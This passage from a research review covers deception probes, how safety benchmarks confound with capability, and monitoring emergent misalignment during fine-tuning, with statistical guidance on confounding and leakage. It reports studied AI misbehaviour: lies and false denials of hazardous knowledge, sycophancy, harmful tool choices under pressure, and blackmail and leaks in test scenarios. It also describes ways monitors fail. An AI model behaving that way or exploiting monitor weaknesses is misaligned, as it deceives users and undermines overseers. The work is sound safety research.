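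The scenario is harder to rule out as an explanation for the probe's scores. A probe that recognises the kind of situation in which researchers test for misalignment could score well on the benchmarks and rarely flag ordinary conversations. Ruling this out would require transcripts of a model behaving well in the same situations. The language-model judge did about as well as the probe, so the result also gives no reason to think that the probe found anything in the activations that was absent from the text.

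### Results by type of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested deception probes on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. They trained the probes on labelled honest and deceptive replies, including 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, at 20 and 66 per cent of the model's depth.

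| Lie in the test set | Earlier layer | Later layer | Trained on the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim about itself to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

For the last column, Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its previous reply had been deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and trained a new probe on half of the resulting activations from each set. They used the later layer for this column.

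The high scores in that column show that the activations contain enough information to separate the two classes in most of these sets. But the probes may have used a shortcut. In the fourth set, for example, every lie is a denial, so a probe could succeed by detecting denials.

The other two columns rule out this kind of shortcut because the training data came from elsewhere. Only the first set had good scores at both layers, and its prompt explicitly tells the model to convince the user of something false. This fits Kumar's finding that a probe may detect an instruction to deceive.

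The probes nearly always scored false denials of hazardous knowledge as less deceptive than honest responses. Moustafa and colleagues take this as evidence that models internally represent such denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. The original benchmark study had found an AUROC of 0.12 for the same kind of lie with a different model, so the reversal is probably not an accident of one experiment. Kumar also found a reversal in the largest Gemma model, where a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs.

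Wording could explain the reversed ranking more simply. Fabrications are usually confident and specific, while a denial of knowledge is a modest claim. A probe that had learned to associate confident detail with lying would give the denial a low score and an honest claim to hazardous knowledge a high one. Of the training sets Moustafa and colleagues compared, omissions worked best for detecting false denials at both layers, as one might expect if omissions resemble denials.

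More flexible probes did not solve the problem. Averaged over the four sets and both layers, logistic regression scored 0.47, and four alternatives scored between 0.41 and 0.48. On Gemma 2 27B, SAE features gave about the same results as the full activations.

Combining all three kinds of lie in the training data did not help either. The mixture was never the best training data for any test set, although Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Varied training data had worked better for Kumar, but Kumar varied only the style and kept the same instruction to give a false answer.

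## Whether safety differences between models are capability differences

Most tests of deception probes compare replies from a single model, so capability is constant, but it can vary when the comparison is between models. A more capable model may behave more safely because it understands requests better, or less safely because it carries out harmful tasks more competently. Its activations may also be easier to probe. An internal measure could therefore predict which models are safe only because it tracks capability.

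### A capability score for each model

Checking this requires one number for each model's capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed this number from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to an average of zero and a variance of one, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count more. They then found the first principal component, the weighted sum of columns that varies most between models, and used each model's value on it as its capability score.

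Their table for chat models had 26 rows and 12 columns, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and general knowledge. The first component explained 70.8 per cent of the variance. This is about what the correlations between the benchmarks would lead one to expect. If every pair of k benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would weight them all equally and explain a share of

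(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average correlation was 0.675, which gives 0.70 for 12 benchmarks. If the benchmarks had equal weights, a model's score would be its average standardised result multiplied by √12. Mixtral 8x22B, which scored 4.85, would then be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average model, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which scored −7.56, would be about 2.2 below it.

A larger and more recent sample gave a similar result. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks using factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but excludes the variance unique to each benchmark. A single factor explained 75 per cent of the total variance, and every benchmark had a correlation above 0.76 with it.

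A factor like this describes only the benchmarks in the table. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave up to ten models a visual pattern-completion test, and the results correlated just 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. A capability score based on exam questions may therefore miss abilities that affect safety, such as using tools or planning.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that such factors often measure a model's size instead of its capability. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, who have no comparable size that predicts their test results. A language model's size predicts its results so well that the main factor can end up as a substitute for the number of parameters. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which then influence benchmark results, with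 some measurement error. After accounting for complexity, this model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. Its capability estimates also predicted results on new benchmarks better than estimates from principal components did.

The capability scores that Ren and colleagues report depend on more than model size. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Falcon 40B scored 0.54, although Llama-3 8B has a fifth of the parameters. Llama-2 7B, which is close in size to Llama-3 8B, scored −1.86. Size and capability are still related closely enough that adjusting for one will usually remove much of the variation in the other.

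### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Ren and colleagues used their capability scores to test whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from capability. They arranged each benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score, which compares only how the two scores rank the models. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

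| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | conversations as people would prefer them | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
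| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | assumptions about people when information is missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The benchmarks at the top of the table correlate with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, which can differ even within one benchmark. In BBQ, it is −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the versions that supply the missing information.

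Ren and colleagues describe the correlations with capability for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low because more capable models do not score better on them. That is reasonable when the concern is safetywashing, but a strong negative correlation can still cause confounding. The correlation for sycophancy is −0.67, which is as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, but negative. Any internal measure that tracked capability would therefore predict sycophancy quite well.

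Whether a measure follows capability can also depend on its formula. The Brier score, a common test of whether a model's stated probabilities are reliable, averages the squared differences between those probabilities and the actual outcomes. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always states a probability of 0.6, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and always states 0.9. Both models' stated probabilities match their accuracy, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure that compares only stated and actual accuracy.

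Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers avoid benchmarks where this correlation is high. They want safety research to pursue goals that can be separated from capability in the data. This is sensible advice for measuring progress, but a benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be relevant to safety. If models give safer medical advice because they know more medicine, the improvement is real, although it would probably have happened without safety research.

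The size of such correlations also depends on which models are in the sample. The chat models in *Safetywashing* ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. A linear relation with a correlation of 0.80 in a wide sample will have a correlation of only 0.55 among models whose capability varies half as much. Studies restricted to leading models should therefore find weaker correlations even if the underlying relation is the same.

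### The metric and the choice of models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, shows how much these correlations can vary. The researchers ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

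In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's correlation with capability across 20 models depended on how the researchers scored the labels.

| R-Judge metric | What it counts | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | correct "unsafe" labels, balanced against false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
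| Balanced accuracy | average accuracy on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | share of safe records labelled safe | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A model can achieve perfect specificity by labelling everything safe, so specificity is not the purer measure of safety. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo had similarly low GPQA scores, but specificities of 0.04 and 0.80. Their balanced accuracies imply that Llama labelled practically every unsafe record correctly and Mistral-Nemo fewer than half, so Llama called almost everything unsafe, while Mistral-Nemo leaned towards "safe". Specificity therefore mostly reflects which label a weak model gives more often, and this tendency need not follow capability.

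F1 has the opposite problem, since it rewards flagging everything. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on R-Judge, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

The audit also shows that correlations from a small panel of models can be misleading. In the first seven models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Models that were better at recognising safe conduct seemed to be worse at refusing harmful work. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Both variables are safety scores, so this change is not direct evidence about capability, but capability correlations were also unstable. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20.

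Chance can produce changes of this size. When two rankings are unrelated, their Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Safety differences at equal capability

Wang, Han and colleagues then combined MMLU and GPQA into one capability score and compared it with behaviour outside the four benchmarks. The score correlated at 0.60 with success at customer service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more capable models among the first 21 tended to behave worse. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers enlarged the panel to 40 models, and it was 0.07 among the 19 new models alone. The difference between the original and enlarged panels could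 be due to chance.

Their clearest evidence of a safety difference beyond capability comes from AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. After adjustment for capability, safety on the two tests correlated at 0.72 across 19 models (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.97). Some models consistently complied with more harmful requests than others that did equally well on exam questions.

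Part of this might still reflect ability. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an agent can score as safe because it is bad at using tools, and exam questions do not measure that skill. Llama-3.1-8B had a low GPQA score but the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models in the common panel, 0.89. However, Mistral-Nemo had an even lower GPQA score and a safety score of only 0.35. The jailbreak test did not involve tools, so incompetence with them can't easily explain why the two tests agree.

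Which developer made a model appears to account for much of the remaining difference. Among developers with at least three models in the enlarged panel, the developer explained roughly a third of the variation in misalignment rankings after adjustment for capability, and more than half of the variation in jailbreak rankings. These groups are small, but differences between developers would make sense if companies train their models differently for safety.

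### More than one kind of safety

If safety differences were only capability differences, safety benchmarks should all rank models in much the same order, or its reverse. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested how many separate dimensions such benchmarks contain. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each question together. Here the test-takers are language models, and a response that the benchmark rewards, usually a safe one, counts as correct. The probability of such a response is

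P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which determines how sharply it separates models. If θ equals b, the probability is 0.5. For a model one unit above the item's difficulty, it is 0.73 when a is 1 and 0.95 when a is 3. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give responses that the benchmark rewards. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same equation and likewise treats θ as a summary of safe behaviour, since there may be no objectively correct answer.

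Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of eight safety benchmarks, then carried out a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77 per cent:

- Refusal strictness is high in models that refuse harmful requests but also refuse harmless ones that look harmful.
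- Truthfulness is high in models that do well on TruthfulQA and on a collection of requests that a model should decline to answer.
- Contextual harm connects a benchmark of plainly harmful requests with one on health questions.

The number of factors is uncertain, because a standard test supported three but a variant of it supported only two. The contrast with capability is still large, since a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in the ten capability benchmarks.

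Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01. Because they are almost uncorrelated, the shares of their variance that capability explains cannot add up to much more than 100 per cent. Capability could explain about half of the variance in each. If it explained 80 per cent of the variance in truthfulness, it could explain no more than about 20 per cent in refusal strictness. The factor analysis does not show how strongly capability correlates with either, but the earlier result for TruthfulQA suggests that it may be more closely related to truthfulness.

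The refusal factor also shows why a single safety score can mislead. Two of the refusal benchmarks had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. A model can therefore score higher on one type of benchmark and lower on the other without getting better or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Separating willingness from ability

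A researcher can also design a test that requires little capability, instead of adjusting for capability afterwards. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models 5,874 simulated tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. In each task, the model could use a safe tool or a harmful one. The tools carried out the dangerous steps, so the model only had to choose between them. Its instructions said that both tools would achieve the goal, but warned against the harmful one and described its consequences. The safe tool returned errors when the model tried it, and messages then put the model under increasing pressure, for example from a deadline or a shortage of money.

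The share of harmful choices under pressure varied widely between models, reaching 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models' safety on the benchmark correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely separate from the tendency to choose harmful tools.

A correlation of 0.10 supports this conclusion only weakly unless it comes from many models. With a dozen models, chance alone would typically move the correlation by about 0.3. The rating is also an imperfect measure of capability. In *Safetywashing*, an earlier version of the rating correlated at 0.62 with the capability score.

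Choosing the safe tool also still requires some understanding. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent names, o4-mini's share of harmful choices rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent, although the tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same. The model may have identified the harm and disregarded it, or it may have relied on the name and given the warning too little attention, a failure that capability could affect.

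### Probe scores and model size

Internal measures can also track capability. Wu and Wei (*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, 2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They wrote their data in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first statement says that the dancer Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the second says that he served in the Marine Corps, and the probe has to identify which is true. Other data covered sycophancy, harmful requests, jailbreaks, violations of a written policy and instructions hidden in documents.

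They measured a probe's error as one minus its AUROC. For the true and false statements, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, to 0.056 in the largest, which has 72 billion. The relation closely followed a power law,

E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size reduces the error by about 14 per cent. The same form of law held for all five families and all six kinds of data, but the rates differed. On true and false statements, doubling the size reduced the error by 24 per cent for Qwen3.5 and by only 7 per cent for Ministral-3.

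The AUROC is 0.82 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.94 for the largest. Size alone predicts this difference, so explaining it doesn't require assuming that the developers' training made the larger model represent truth more clearly. The larger model probably also knows more facts, including where Darnell served, and a probe can't recover a fact that the model never learned.

The number of training examples changes how large this effect looks. Wu and Wei found that larger models need fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while the largest needed 240. Their combined law for size and labels gives the following AUROCs:

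| Training labels | 0.5 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

The law was off by 0.03 on average for these models, so the figures are approximate. Many safety probes are trained on at most a few thousand examples, and in that range model size has a large effect on the score. This might explain why the sabotage probes in *Telling FIBS* worked best on larger models.

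It would be fairer to compare each model's probe performance with what its size predicts. Within the Qwen2.5 family, little difference remains after accounting for size, since no model's error was more than 0.012 from the fitted line. Differences between families are larger and may reflect training data or methods.

Wu and Wei used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and their labels describe the text rather than the model's behaviour. Their results therefore show that falsehood and harm in a text are easier to detect with larger models, but not that larger models are safer. A large model could recognise a harmful request more clearly than a small one and still be more likely to comply.

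### Changes in one model during fine-tuning

A researcher can hold size constant by following one model as its behaviour changes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

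They first found a direction in each model's activations for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction was the difference between the mean activation on prompts that described the trait and the mean activation on prompts that described its opposite. They then fine-tuned the models, pausing every ten steps to run 115 neutral prompts. At each of these checkpoints, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction, which gave seven numbers.

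One axis explained 78.6 per cent of the variance in these numbers between fine-tuning runs. Movement along it mainly meant lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. It may be an axis of misalignment, but runs with harmless fine-tuning are needed to check.

Nghiem and colleagues included such a control by fine-tuning the models on school mathematics. In Llama and Gemma, this moved the activations in almost exactly the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice did, but less far. In those two models, the axis therefore seems to measure how much fine-tuning has changed the model in general. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless runs differed from the bad medical advice runs somewhat in direction as well as in distance.

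In a stricter comparison, they fine-tuned each model separately on two sets of advice about extreme sports, which had the same questions but dangerous answers in one and harmless answers in the other. Models trained on the dangerous answers gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions in 7.4 to 26.4 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.46 per cent for models trained on the harmless answers. Yet the harmless data moved the activations 72 per cent as far as the dangerous data in Llama and 65 per cent as far in Qwen, so monitoring only the distance could easily flag harmless fine-tuning as dangerous.

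The pattern across all seven traits distinguished the two versions much better. A monitor trained on earlier runs missed 6.2 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9 per cent of the safe ones. This is good evidence that it detects more than the amount of fine-tuning. It could instead be detecting differences in style, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless answers while the dangerous ones came from an existing dataset.

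In their main test, Nghiem and colleagues used three sets of training data that the monitor had not seen. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its usable responses were misaligned, and 217 of the 468 checkpoints met that definition. The table shows the results for the trait monitor and some simpler alternatives.

| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
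|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Position on the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The total change in activations, which contains no information about traits, ranked checkpoints well. The traits ranked them better only when used with a nonlinear method, such as a random forest. A second nonlinear method reached 0.983, so the improvement doesn't depend on one algorithm.

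Selected directions also did much better than random ones here. With a random forest, seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for unrelated properties such as humour and formality missed 36.9 per cent. Selection matters most in small sets, and these had only seven directions. The total change missed fewer checkpoints than the random or the unrelated directions, probably because it uses the whole activation.

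Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities, so its capability can change even when its size does not. Nghiem and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing training settings that kept responses coherent and by excluding incoherent responses from the misalignment rate. A capability test at each checkpoint would show whether the dangerous runs lost more ability than the harmless ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) recommends the same principle.

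The monitor also did not transfer reliably to new models. Without adjustment, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. After recalibration on that model's data, it missed 16.4 per cent of them. It transferred well to Phi-4, a model of similar size.

### Predicting safety across a panel of models

A monitor calibrated separately for each model cannot explain why some models are safer than others. Explaining this would require an internal measure, a safety result and a capability score for each of many models. A brief search of research preprints found no study that uses activations to predict safety across many models, whether or not it adjusts for capability.

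The results in this section suggest what such a study would find if its internal measure followed only capability. Suppose the measure is the AUROC of a probe for true statements, and its correlation with capability is 0.9. ETHICS scores had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, so the probe's AUROC would have a correlation of 0.74 with ETHICS scores. Its correlation with safety on the sycophancy benchmark would be −0.60, so the models whose activations best separate truth from falsehood would appear the most sycophantic. Adjusting for capability would bring both correlations to zero, apart from any error in the capability score.

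Detecting a link that capability doesn't explain would take many models. Wang, Han and colleagues estimated that with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only partial correlations of roughly 0.62 or more. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with the same reliability would take about 85 models, and more if many of them were closely related.

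## Designing controls and knowing what they leave open

Adjusting for capability removes all of its influence only if the capability score contains no error. Real scores contain some error, as do measures of difficulty and confidence, so part of these factors' influence remains after adjustment and looks like an effect of the probe. This is called residual confounding. A researcher can also adjust for the wrong variable, or introduce the confounder into the features while trying to remove it.

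### Errors in the control variable

In the worked example used earlier, a generic factor G correlated 0.8 with the probe score P and 0.7 with the behaviour B. P and B had no other link, so they correlated 0.56, and controlling for G gave a partial correlation of zero. Now suppose the researcher has only an imperfect measure of G with a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of its variance comes from G and the rest is noise. The noise multiplies each correlation with G by √0.7, so the product of the two correlations falls from 0.56 to 0.392. The partial correlation becomes

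(0.56 − 0.392) / √(0.552 × 0.657) ≈ 0.28

With 100 models, a partial correlation of 0.28 has a p-value of about 0.005. A researcher would probably report that the probe predicts safety beyond capability, although in this example it does not.

Westfall and Yarkoni show that more data makes this error more likely, because a larger sample makes any association easier to detect, including one the adjustment failed to remove. The table gives the chance of a significant result in the example, assuming normal distributions and independent models. A sound test would give 5 per cent throughout.

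| Reliability of the measure of G | Partial correlation | 20 models | 100 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 7% | 20% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 13% | 53% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 21% | 80% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 38% | 98% | over 99% |

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with simulated data for 120 summer days, where heat increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the association between sales and deaths. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. Controlling for the ratings failed to remove the association in 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions.

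Researchers can often reduce the error in a measure of difficulty by collecting more attempts at each question. If one attempt measures a question's difficulty with a reliability of 0.4, the average of k attempts has a reliability of 0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1)), which is 0.80 for six attempts and 0.93 for twenty. It is harder to improve a measure of capability, because adding exam questions won't help if the relevant ability is planning or using tools.

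Another option is to account for measurement error in the analysis. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate relations between the underlying variables instead of their noisy measures. If the reliability is unknown, they suggest repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values. In the example, assuming the correct reliability of 0.7 gives a partial correlation of zero, while assuming 0.8 gives 0.14 and assuming 0.6 gives −0.28. A researcher who could not narrow this range would not know whether the probe had a positive link with the behaviour, a negative one or none.

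Measurement error can also make one factor look like two. Suppose a probe and an entropy score both measure a model's confidence, each with its own noise. Adding either measure to the other will then improve predictions, and a researcher may conclude that the probe detects something besides confidence. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that, with 300 observations, both measures appear to contribute separately more than 65 per cent of the time when each has a reliability of 0.8 and the underlying factor correlates 0.5 with the outcome.

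### Adjusting for the wrong variable

A partial correlation of zero can also occur when the internal state behind P influences G, and G then influences B. In that case, adjusting for G is over-adjustment, because it removes a real path from the internal state to the behaviour.

Controlling for capability can hide a real link between a probe and safety. Suppose some models are better than others at keeping track of what a reader knows. This skill raises their benchmark scores and lets them deceive more convincingly. A probe that measured the skill would predict successful deception across models. Adjusting for benchmark scores would remove much of that association, even though the probe measured part of what makes the deception possible.

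Whether to adjust for capability therefore depends on the question. Suppose two models each try to deceive the user in 30 of 100 tests. The weaker model succeeds 5 times and the stronger one 20 times. The two are equally inclined to deceive, so a comparison adjusted for capability might correctly show no difference. But the stronger model deceives users four times as often, so a company deciding which model to release needs the unadjusted figures as well.

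Adjusting for a variable is risky if the deception may have affected it, and the order of events helps to identify such variables. A question's difficulty is settled before the model starts to answer, so it cannot result from deception in the answer. Length and confidence develop during the answer and may result from the deception. A researcher who adjusts for length or confidence should also report the result without the adjustment.

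Adjusting for a variable that both the internal state and the behaviour influence can create an association where none existed. Suppose P and B are unrelated but each correlates 0.6 with the length of the response. Controlling for length gives a partial correlation of (0 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or −0.56. Among responses of equal length, those with a high P tend to have a low B, because a higher P can offset a lower B in producing the same length. Epidemiologists call a shared effect like length a collider.

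Selecting data by a common effect of the probe's flag and the harm causes the same bias. Suppose a company reviews a response if the probe flags it or a user complains. Out of 1,000 responses, users complain about the 500 harmful ones, and the probe flags half of all responses at random. The company then reviews 500 harmful responses, half of them flagged, and 250 harmless ones, all of them flagged. The probe's AUROC is 0.5 on all the responses but 0.25 on the reviewed ones. Someone who tested the probe only on reviewed responses could wrongly conclude that its scores were reversed.

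### Leakage during adjustment

Researchers who predict illness or behaviour from brain scans often regress a confounder out of every feature and train a classifier on what remains. If they fit this regression before setting the test data aside, the test data affect the training features, a form of data leakage. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2021) compared fitting the regression before and after setting the test data aside, when predicting sex from brain activity with brain size as a confounder. Fitting it only on the training data gave a better estimate of performance on new people.

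The effect of such mistakes varies widely. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately made several of them while predicting three characteristics of young people from brain scans. The first row of the table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values for a sound analysis, and the other rows give how much each mistake changed it.

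| Analysis | Attention problems | Age | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Regressing out confounders before the split | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Selecting features on all the data | +0.47 | +0.03 | +0.17 |
| Duplicating a fifth of the people | +0.28 | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Regressing out confounders too early lowered the scores, so it could hide a real effect. The other two mistakes raised the scores, most of all where the scans predicted nothing. Probe researchers can make close equivalents of those two mistakes by using all the data to choose SAE features or a layer, or by putting attempts at the same question in both the training and test sets.

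Confound regression can leak information even when it is fitted only on training data. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings of 126 people, with an AUROC of 0.71. When they regressed age, sex, education and a depression score out of the features, fitting the regression only on training data, the AUROC rose to 0.86. Removing confounders usually lowers a score, so this increase was suspicious.

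To find the cause, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each speech feature among the participants, which removed its connection with ADHD. After they regressed out the depression score, the shuffled features still predicted ADHD with an AUROC of 0.84. The adjustment had evidently added information about the depression score to the features, and depression was closely related to ADHD in this sample.

Regressing difficulty out of an SAE feature can make difficulty easier to recover from it. Suppose the feature is on (1) for 30 per cent of hard questions and 20 per cent of easy ones, and off (0) for the rest. The regression subtracts each group's average, so the feature's value becomes 0.7 or −0.3 for a hard question and 0.8 or −0.2 for an easy one. The adjusted feature has zero correlation with difficulty, as intended, but a decision tree can now use it to classify every question correctly as hard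 or easy, which was impossible with the original feature.

Hamdan and colleagues found this leakage with several nonlinear methods but not with linear ones. It occurred with features that take few distinct values or have skewed distributions, and it grew with the number of features. SAE features are numerous, skewed and mostly zero, so a nonlinear classifier trained on adjusted SAE features seems especially prone to it.

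A score that rises after adjustment is a warning sign of leakage, though removing a confounder can also uncover a signal that it had masked. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a small rise and attributes it to leakage. Shuffling the features can confirm leakage, but it failed to detect it in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* describes another check, which tests whether the adjusted features still predict the confounder. This check should use the same type of classifier as the probe, because in the example above a linear classifier would miss a problem that a decision tree would find at once.

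Researchers can avoid regression by choosing cases in which the confounder is balanced, but this discards data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women by strength. Most of the strongest and weakest people have no match, so the researcher can draw conclusions only about the middle of the range. Matching safe and unsafe models by capability could similarly exclude the most capable models, which may matter most.

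### Related models and missing ones

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. For a correlation between two measures, a common approximation divides the number of models by

1 + (m − 1)ab

where m is the number of models per developer, and a and b are the shares of each measure's variance that lie between developers. With 40 models, four per developer, and a and b both 0.7, the divisor is about 2.5, so the sample is worth about 16 independent models. The smallest partial correlation that a study could reliably detect then rises from about 0.44 to 0.67.

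Wang and colleagues audited agent benchmarks and found that safety on AgentHarm seemed more closely related to resisting jailbreaks than to avoiding blackmail and leaks. The uncertainty interval for the difference between the two correlations was 0.07 to 1.10 when they resampled individual models, but it extended down to zero when they resampled whole developers. When they left out one developer at a time, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity ranged from −0.22 to 0.39.

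Missing models add further uncertainty. Two models could not complete AgentHarm's tool-based tasks, so Wang and colleagues calculated their main correlation of 0.72 without them. If both had received a safety score of 0.90, the interval obtained by resampling developers would have been −0.22 to 0.90.

### A protocol

The following steps guard against most of these problems. The order matters because each step limits the choices in the next.

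1. State the claim and the unit it concerns, such as a token, a response, a question or a model. "This probe detects lies" is a claim about responses. "Models that represent honesty more clearly lie less" is a claim about models, and even a million responses from one model cannot test it.

2. List the generic factors that vary between those units. For each, note whether it arises before the behaviour or could result from it, and estimate how reliably the study can measure it.

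3. Fix the baselines before seeing any results. They should include the strongest predictor that a sceptic would propose, trained on the same labels as the probe. The features, the type of classifier and the criterion for success also belong in this plan, as in Bulut's test of early signals.

4. Choose between within-group testing, matched data and adjustment. Comparing responses to the same prompt holds constant everything about the prompt, including factors nobody thought to measure. Matching controls only the factors that the researcher matches, and it discards data. Adjustment keeps all the data but depends on an accurate measure and on the right form of relation.

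5. Hold out whole questions, scenarios or model families, depending on the claim. Choose layers, features and settings without using the held-out groups.

6. Report how much the probe adds to the baseline, with an interval that allows for the groups. To calculate one, draw groups at random with replacement, keep all the responses in each group drawn, and recompute the difference between the baseline with and without the probe. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval. If each group contains 20 nearly identical responses, an interval that treats them as independent is more than four times too narrow.

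7. Before claiming that a probe adds nothing, set an equivalence margin, the largest gain that would be too small to matter. The claim is justified only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

Bulut's test shows why the last step is necessary. Its interval was too wide to rule out a substantial gain, and Bulut had set no margin, so the test failed to detect a gain but didn't show that there was none.

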